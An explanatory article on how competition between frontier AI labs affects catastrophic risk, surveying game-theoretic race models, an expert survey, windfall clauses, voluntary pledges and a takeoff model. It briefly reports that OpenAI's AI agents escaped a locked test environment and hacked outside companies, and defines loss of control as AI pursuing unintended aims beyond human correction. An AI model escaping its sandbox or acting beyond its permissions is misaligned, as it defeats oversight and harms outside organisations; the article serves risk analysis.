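# How competitive pressure and broken commitments affect catastrophic risk from advanced AI

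## Why rivalry might make advanced AI more dangerous

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to go faster because others might arrive first. The term is most often applied to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development down, but the labs have kept competing. The usual explanation is that a lab that slows down alone will lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Governments reason about one another in much the same way. People disagree about how much this rivalry adds to the danger, and how far laws, markets and professional habits can correct for it.

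The danger takes two main forms. Loss of control means an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and people can no longer stop or correct it. Mass misuse means people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or crippling a country's power supply. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover. They argue that race dynamics make every kind of AI disaster more likely and more severe.

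At the end of 2026 the main rivals are three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commentators disagree about who is ahead. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, ranked Anthropic and Google ahead of OpenAI, because Anthropic had just raised $107 billion around its stock-market debut and had earned $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion. A week earlier Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had rated Anthropic and OpenAI about even. Chinese developers are not far behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

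Risk depends more on how close the labs are to each other than on how they rank. A lab with a close rival gains more from cutting corners on safety than a lab with a long lead does. A lab's position also affects its funding. Pejic described Anthropic and OpenAI before the debut as one bad stock market away from falling behind.

### Why care costs time

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three worked at OpenAI, describes what responsible development requires. A careful developer tests its system during development, studies the likely social effects, delays release until the evidence is good enough, and sometimes abandons a project. All of this uses engineers and computing power that could have gone into a more capable model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the resulting delay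 the "alignment tax", a common term. OpenAI accepted a similar delay in the summer of 2026. After its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, it paused its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

How much a delay hurts a company depends on how valuable it is to be first. The first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce chips and researchers. But Askell and her co-authors conceded that latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what regulators do. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, the pressure to cut safety is weaker than most people in the field assume.

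### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can describe the problem compactly. In a simple example, two labs, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
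|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or go fast. If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast and taking the market. If Lab B goes fast, Lab A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Lab A does better by going fast whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both go fast and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by being careful.

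This is the prisoner's dilemma, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s as a story about two captured partners in crime, each tempted to betray the other. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells it. A player defects by doing what is better for itself when everyone would be better off if all held back. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is for both labs to go fast. Trust does not help, because a lab that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by going fast.

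The reward for going fast against a careful rival could drop from 4 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because a rushed system might ruin its own maker or because fines and lost customers reduce the gain.

| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Going fast is still the best reply to a fast rival, but being careful is now the best reply to a careful one. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both labs are careful and one where both go fast, and both labs prefer the careful one. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. If Lab A thinks Lab B will be careful with probability p, Lab A's expected payoff is 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from going fast. Being careful is therefore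 better when p is above one half. With the payoffs in the first table, being careful is worth 3p and going fast is worth 1 + 3p, so going fast is better at any level of trust.

Askell and colleagues use a general version of this comparison to identify what favours cooperation. Labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, and when they expect to gain more from mutual care (the 3), lose less if a rival cheats (the 0), gain less from cheating (the 4), and fare worse if both race (the 1).

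*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that which game the labs are in depends on the chance of disaster. If winning the race is worth W, disaster means a loss of D, and a system has probability q of escaping control, then building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero if nobody builds. Building alone has a negative value once q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold the race is a stag hunt, in which each lab does best to hold back if the others do. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster; if the two are equal in size, it is 50 percent. The fear of losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, because it matters only when the rival is already building. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, confronts states with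 a "trust dilemma" and not a prisoner's dilemma.

The weak spot is W. One reader of the post objected that people in charge may expect enormous personal gains, such as a much longer life, and may weigh those against the danger. The players' beliefs about q also matter, whatever its true value.

Rivals may also simply prefer racing, a case game theorists call Deadlock. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits this pattern when viewed alone, since two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get only 1 each. But risk builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent, both would do better by always being safe, even though the unsafe move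 stays tempting in every round.

Real labs differ from all these players in ways that can make cooperation easier or harder, and published race models try to capture some of these differences. Labs interact repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect retaliation later, which makes cooperation easier. But cooperation is harder because care is a matter of degree, outsiders can rarely see how much care a lab takes, and a lab may defect unintentionally because it misjudged the danger. Very rapid progress would also leave less time for retaliation, making the situation more like a single-round game.

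### Companies, states and colleagues

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers. Distinguishing them is useful because their prizes and possible remedies differ.

Companies compete for customers, capital and talent. A government can in principle change the incentives for all of them at once by imposing a common limit, but Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can move abroad fairly easily.

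States compete for security, which may depend more on their AI capability relative to rivals than on its absolute level. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security. No higher authority can impose a rule on both countries, so they have to make one themselves and find ways to check that both comply.

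Inside a single organisation, people and teams compete for promotion, computing power and credit for launches. An engineer who reports a fault may suffer personally for the delay, while the company or the public benefits. Managers could change those incentives without the agreement of competitors, so this level of rivalry is, in principle, the easiest to fix. But outside pressure also affects what happens inside an organisation. Abraham and colleagues cite Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win the race. Rivalry between states also puts pressure on companies. Axios reported that American labs fear they would lose the lead in AI to China if they slowed down.

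### Does competition defeat good intentions?

Many people in the field think rivalry makes advanced AI more dangerous. A lab's leaders may want to be careful, but if one competitor cuts its testing to get ahead, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and in their account it can continue until winning is barely worthwhile. Part of the added danger is a hazard externality, a risk to people who are neither owners nor customers, which a lab in a hurry doesn't account for. A company can lose no more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount barely affects its decisions. Careful leadership offers little protection, because the least careful developer may win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first" (ASI is artificial superintelligence).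 The result is institutional defection, in which an organisation or state abandons a shared rule or its own pledge because keeping it would put it at a disadvantage.

Others observe that firms in the rest of the economy compete heavily without a collapse in safety. Drug companies gain enormously from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible reason, according to Askell and colleagues, is that regulators, courts and customers penalize unsafe firms, which raises the minimum level of safety to one people can accept. Employees also have consciences and professional standards, and whole industries learn from accidents what to fix. Frontier labs have some of the same motives. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that customers or the fear of costly regulation may make safety profitable, but adds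 that fierce competition can distort that calculation.

Correction works best when failures are frequent, visible and survivable, as with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is much less reassuring for loss of control. Customers cannot inspect a neural network for hidden aims, the victims may not be customers, no insurer could cover the damage, and nobody would be left to learn from an accident that caused extinction. Askell and colleagues made most of these points in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically. There is more law now, but in a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety wrote that coordinated pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

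### What 272 experts thought

The broadest recent survey of opinion on the matter is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 panel members, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the members with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that the world carries on as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

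In the study by Saeri and colleagues, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With precautions, their estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. This may mean that the experts think racing is comparatively easy to mitigate, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

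Experts on the panel expressed both of the views above. One pointed out that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars and would not be held liable if everyone died. Another thought that a little coordination would help a lot, since no developer wants an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979. This expert suggested that labs set up a joint insurance company and use it to police each other.

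Only 68 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, but also losses above $100 billion. One participant noted that a million software engineers out of work for a year at $100,000 each would reach that sum, even in an otherwise flourishing economy. The 16.6 percent also can't simply be added to the estimates for other risks, because the categories overlap. If a rushed model helped someone build a bioweapon, an expert could reasonably count the deaths under competition, capabilities or weapons.

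Most importantly, the study measures the panel's judgement. It doesn't count accidents caused by racing or compare hurried labs with patient ones. The panel gave its last ratings in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

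## Models in which safety costs speed

A two-by-two table leaves out how careful each lab is, how far apart the labs are and how long the race lasts. Researchers have built models that include these factors, and much of the later work extends one of two designs. In both, a team that takes precautions moves more slowly than one that doesn't.

### One race, one winner

The older design comes from *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and other resources, and c is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI succeeds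 with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A company that would lose its whole market to the winner has high enmity even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

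Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with probability s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

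A leader that wants to stay ahead can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by being less safe, and neither team reduces safety further. If the gap Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

For example, suppose the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, 0.3/0.5 or 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth just under 0.5 to the runner-up, more than the 0.4 it would get by losing. When the leader's level is 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the runner-up. If enmity were 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 percent. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but the capability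 gap widened to 0.5, there would be no risk.

In this model, the runner-up limits its safety cuts because a reckless win is worth so little that it would rather lose to a safer rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker result for a winner-takes-all race in which the same catastrophe hits everyone, whoever deploys first. The loss cancels out when each player compares its options, so the players race however large the catastrophe would be.

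### More enmity, more rivals, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the capabilities that teams might have. The table uses their formulas with µ set to 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
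| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to win. Adding teams raises the risk because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams drawn at random, so the leader has less room to slow down for safety.

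Teams that can see a close rival have a much stronger reason to cut safety than teams that know nothing about their own position and so can't tell whether the contest is close. If a team without this information cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth es more than a loss. But the cut also adds a risk of ε to the 1 in n races it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

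In some cases, sharing information or adding teams lowers the risk. When µ is only 0.5, so that skimping on safety matters more than skill, two teams with enmity 0.5 face a 78 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and a 67 percent risk if both capabilities are public. When µ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely wins in a larger field.

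In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought real teams were close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier labs now sell their models and outsiders rank them, which puts the labs nearer the right-hand column. Secrecy would not be an easy remedy, because it also makes trust and agreements between teams harder to achieve.

### A race over many rounds

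*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts W rounds. In each round, a player either follows safety precautions or ignores them. A safe player pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe player pays nothing and moves at a higher speed v, finishing in W/v rounds. Players earn a little income each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize B, shared if players tie. A player that is unsafe throughout has a probability r of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In the basic version, its rival loses nothing.

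The 100 players in this population compare earnings and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Occasionally, they try a strategy at random. A strategy usually spreads if it earns more than the alternative when half of its opponents are safe and half are unsafe.

The results depend on how close the finish is. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round and the ordinary income hardly matters. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast and face a 60 percent risk, the average earnings per round are roughly as follows.

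| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe players split a prize worth 100 per round, so each gets 50. An unsafe player facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which raises its value to 150 per round, but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it. The unsafe player's expected payoff is therefore 60, and the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players split the 150 and face the same risk, so each expects 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both were safe.

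In general, players do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − r)v/2, or r > 1 − 1/v. Safe play spreads if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − r)(v + v/2), or r > 1 − 1/(3v). When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and they create three zones:

- Above 78 percent, safe play spreads without any help and also pays the players best.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though the players would earn more if all were safe. Han and his co-authors call this the dilemma zone.
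- Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and the players earn more from it, because they reach the prize sooner. This is the innovation zone.

The type of game can also change with the level of risk. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, if each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium below a risk of about 52 percent. From there to 92 percent, the race is an assurance game, in which mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria. Above 92 percent, mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

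Retaliation, which usually helps cooperation in repeated games, does little in a short race. Han and colleagues added players who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move, but the thresholds stayed the same. By the time these players react, an unsafe opponent is already ahead. More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams it runs from 33 to 94 percent, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from the rest.

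If the finish is very far away, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and players can take too little risk instead of too much. Suppose each round brings in 4 for the players to share, safety costs 1 and nobody detects unsafe work. Players who copy their opponent's last move then displace unsafe players once the risk passes 25 percent. Yet everyone would earn more by being unsafe until the risk reaches 50 percent. Han and his co-authors conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

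That advice depends on their measure of social welfare, which is the players' average earnings. They also tested a version in which a disaster hurts the safe rival too, and the thresholds for short races didn't change, because a player that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. But the measure doesn't include people outside the race. With a 10 percent risk and unsafe players 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development gives higher average earnings. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by more than about 2.3 times the value of the prize, universal safety would be better. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the true innovation zone is probably far smaller than the one calculated from the formula.

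### Unequal players

The population in that race is fully mixed, so anyone may compete with anyone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. A square grid, on which everyone has four neighbours, makes hardly any difference. A network with a few highly connected hubs makes unsafe play rarer over much of the dilemma zone, though the dilemma persists in part of it.

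The likely reason is that neighbours copy a successful hub, so it ends up surrounded by players who act as it does. This favours safe hubs over unsafe ones, because safe players get high payoffs when paired with each other. The researchers then made some players permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone of a short race, fixing the hubs this way sharply reduced unsafe play elsewhere. In a long race, one permanently safe player in the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where unsafe play would have brought higher payoffs.

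This is weaker support than it seems for regulating a few leading companies first, because most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours. The benefit therefore depends mostly on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. The simulated populations also ranged from 100 to about 1,000 players, while there are only a handful of frontier labs. With so few labs, the capability gap in the one-winner race is probably a better guide to the effect of inequality.

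### When care is the better choice

Askell and colleagues instead asked what would make cooperation rational. Their five conditions, introduced earlier, are high trust, a shared upside, low exposure to a rival that cheats, low advantage from cheating and a shared downside.

Even a modest change in one of them can matter. In the earlier assurance game, a lab expected to do better by being careful only if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. If the careful lab got 0.5 instead of 0 when its rival cheated, that threshold would fall to one third.

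In the race models, enmity increases a lab's exposure, because losing to a rival that cheats is worse. Having a close rival increases the advantage of cheating, because a small cut in safety may decide the race. Fines, liability and customer demand also affect these payoffs.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a lab can see that its rival has little to gain from cheating, it has more reason to trust that rival, and the rival has more reason to trust it in return. Distrust can build in the same way. Askell and her co-authors therefore recommend correcting false beliefs as an early step, such as labs' belief that their interests conflict more than they do.

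### Sharing the winnings

Making the prize less exclusive can lower both enmity and the advantage of cheating. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Its main aims were to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lost their jobs to it, rather than to slow a race. The donation depends on how large a firm's profits are relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of that total, 1 percent of the slice from 0.1 to 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice from 1 to 10 percent, and half of anything above. A firm that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion.

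*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the one-winner race a promise that the winner will donate a share τ (tau) of the prize. If g measures how much firms mind the money going to good causes, on the same 0-to-1 scale as enmity, the promise reduces enmity from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

Suppose that in the earlier example, where the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the winner donates half of the prize and g is 0.2. Enmity falls to about 0.28, which is less than the gap, so the leader can be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 despite the donation, and the runner-up's rises from 0.3 to 0.65. Both gain because the 40 percent risk of disaster is gone.

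Under the original schedule, the firm with $5 trillion in profits would donate just under 10 percent of them. In the same example, that share only reduces enmity to 0.46 and the risk of disaster from 40 to 35 percent. A clause meant to slow a race would have to require far larger donations than the one O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the windfall clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no firm gives anything up alone. They find that firms usually gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. But a leader that already knows its lead is long enough for it to be completely safe has nothing to gain, and could block the agreement by refusing to join. Enforcement is a harder problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and open evasion, and Bova and colleagues add that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough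 to disrupt the courts.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets players in the many-round race agree beforehand to be safe. The agreement holds only if both sign. If one of them then cheats, the other player or an outside institution can slow the cheater down. Players who refuse to sign can go as fast as they like without penalty.

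At low risk, players who openly refused to sign the agreement took over, which gave players the highest payoffs. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful players signed, kept their word, punished cheats, and went fast against anyone who wouldn't sign, so nobody could free-ride on their caution by refusing. At high risk, most players played safe without an agreement. The arrangement therefore gave good results in all three zones without anyone having to measure the risk first.

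Deterring cheating required strong penalties. In the main runs, punishment cut a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe player. When punishing slowed the punisher by the same amount, some cheaters survived. A milder institutional penalty, which only slowed cheaters to the speed of safe players, worked less well in the dilemma zone. The punisher also has to notice the cheating, which is difficult when safety work happens inside a company. These results offer little support for pledges that carry no penalty.

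### Rules for everyone

Unlike with a pledge, nobody can opt out of regulation. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a legal minimum for safety in the one-winner race, but one is easy to add. In the example with a gap of 0.3, if no team may go below a safety level of 0.7, the runner-up can no longer undercut a leader whose safety is 1.0. The leader can therefore choose 1.0, and the risk falls from 40 percent to zero. A modest minimum can thus raise the leader's safety above the level it requires, provided that the regulator can measure safety and stop anyone who falls short.

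The many-round race suggests that a penalty's size and target matter. In the 2019 version, an unsafe player that gets caught loses its income for that round. When a huge prize is near, that loss makes no difference, and neither threshold depends on the chance of getting caught. To deter unsafe play, a regulator would have to threaten the prize or slow the offender down.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests that kind of penalty. It finds that safe play spreads through the whole dilemma zone if punishment can stop an unsafe player completely, even when it also stops the punisher. But punishment that slows unsafe players a lot and punishers only a little also suppresses unsafe work in the innovation zone, where the players would have gained from it. Rewards that speed up safe players avoid this problem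 in several of the scenarios studied.

To avoid over-regulating, a regulator has to know the risk and how much speed developers gain by skipping safety, and neither is clear when a technology is new. By the time they are clear, the technology may be too entrenched to control. In the models, over-regulating and under-regulating are comparable mistakes because both reduce the players' earnings. Someone who also counts harm to outsiders, especially irreversible harm, would accept more over-regulation in exchange for less risk.

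### What the models take for granted

The usual story about racing is coherent, since teams in these models can all want to avoid a disaster, understand the danger correctly and still end up with a high chance of one. But nobody has measured enmity, the capability gap or the risk of disaster for real labs, so every percentage above follows from numbers that a modeller chose.

The models also assume that safety work slows development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a central assumption of its argument that racing increases risk. The assumption is plausible for long tests and delayed releases, but less so for work that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably, which customers want and competition may therefore encourage.

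Both basic designs also have a single finishing line. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which leading is always worth something but nobody wins outright. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models such a race. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to the maximum, and the danger depends on how far the best AI has moved beyond a safety threshold. The firms are more likely to hold back if safety research advances quickly, if the hazard is greater and if they care more about the future. But an equilibrium in which both firms race can still exist without a finishing line, even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development possibly can.

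*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research in this area, observes that AI development need not become an arms race if institutions and markets favour cooperation, for instance through safety tests shared between labs. It lists how public scandals affect developers' incentives as an open question. The two basic designs can't answer this question because their payoffs stay fixed for the whole race and no accident during it can change a player's view of the risk.

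## Models that estimate how much risk racing adds

To estimate how much danger rivalry adds, a model has to compare racing labs with the same labs under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison. Its main scenario assumes that three racing labs finish the last stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule would lengthen that stretch to 69 months and cut the chance to 5.8 percent. Because the starting figures are assumed, they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The model calculates how much the labs would slow down, and how much safer they would be, if their incentives changed.

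### Computing power, capability and safety knowledge

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent at full speed. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

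A lab has to quadruple the computing power it gives to research to double the pace of capability growth. Better AI also makes research ten times as productive by the end of the period as at the start. At full speed, the capability index therefore takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 more to reach the end.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes all later systems less dangerous. The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet:

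λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of capability F in use, and it lasts as long as the system exists. The second term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it ends when capability research stops. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both terms. A year of safety research at the full-speed share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the later hazard by 0.36. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard summed over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.39 therefore gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

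A lab that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the systems it already has. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra exposure increases it. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add risk.

### Why the labs hurry

Each lab picks one research share for the whole period. Arriving sooner brings forward the lab's income, which the model discounts at 0.25 percent a month. It also raises the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A lab one year ahead of both its rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

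A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three, but each lab considers only its own loss. The other two-thirds of the loss is the hazard externality.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. When the labs are level, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent in discounting and 2.5 percent in better odds of the prize, or 2.75 percent in total. Because the lab counts only a third of the loss, the reduction has to be three times as large, 8.25 percent. For N labs, this hurdle is

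r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the discount rate, κ (kappa) is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The three terms are discounting, the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. With three labs they come to 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent. Under a common rule all labs arrive together, so speed wins nobody the prize, and the rule counts the whole loss. Only the 0.25 percent remains.

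### What a common rule changes

The table shows what happens when Gan removes these incentives. The 37-month figure in the second row follows from the paper's formula for arrival times.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No hazard externality** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
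| **No contest for the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only the remaining 39 percent. The two figures average 65 percent. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the loss needs only a third as much incentive to speed up.

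The common rule drastically limits capability research, leaving it about 1/1,700 of the labs' computing power. The takeoff still finishes only because that power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. A one-year delay is easier to imagine as policy and achieves about 40 percent of the rule's reduction in risk. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes both the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit to customers of better AI.

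In this model, requiring more safety research still leaves the risk high if labs keep racing. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 53.6 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4.1 percent. An agreement that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, like the White House Accord of September 2026, therefore doesn't slow the race in the model. The 53.6 percent estimate may be too high, though, because the model assumes labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, and real labs could hardly stop serving them.

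### Restraint by one lab, openness by all

If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent research share on its own, its two rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring.

This is mainly because two of the three sources of danger remain. By the model's formula, the risk would be about 61 percent if the rivals didn't react. They do slow down a little, because each now has a roughly even chance of winning the prize, so going faster gains them slightly less.

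The high starting risk also makes one lab's restraint look weaker. When a catastrophe is this likely, removing one source of danger still leaves it likely. Measured by cumulative hazard, restraint by one lab alone achieves about 41 percent of the reduction that the common rule does. A promise by all three labs to go slowly would achieve the full reduction if they kept it, but each would gain by breaking it.

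In Gan's model, labs also reach the coordinated pace if they all publish all their capability findings at once. They then share a single frontier and arrive together, so research can't improve any lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab's extra research also moves the shared frontier only a third as far as it would have moved the lab's own. This reduces the time the lab gains in the same proportion as the share of the loss it takes into account, so the hazard externality disappears too.

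Actual publication falls short of this ideal. If labs publish late or keep some research private, some of the racing returns. Foreign competitors can also read what the labs publish. The model considers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it leaves out people who might use the findings to cause harm.

### How much depends on the 75 percent

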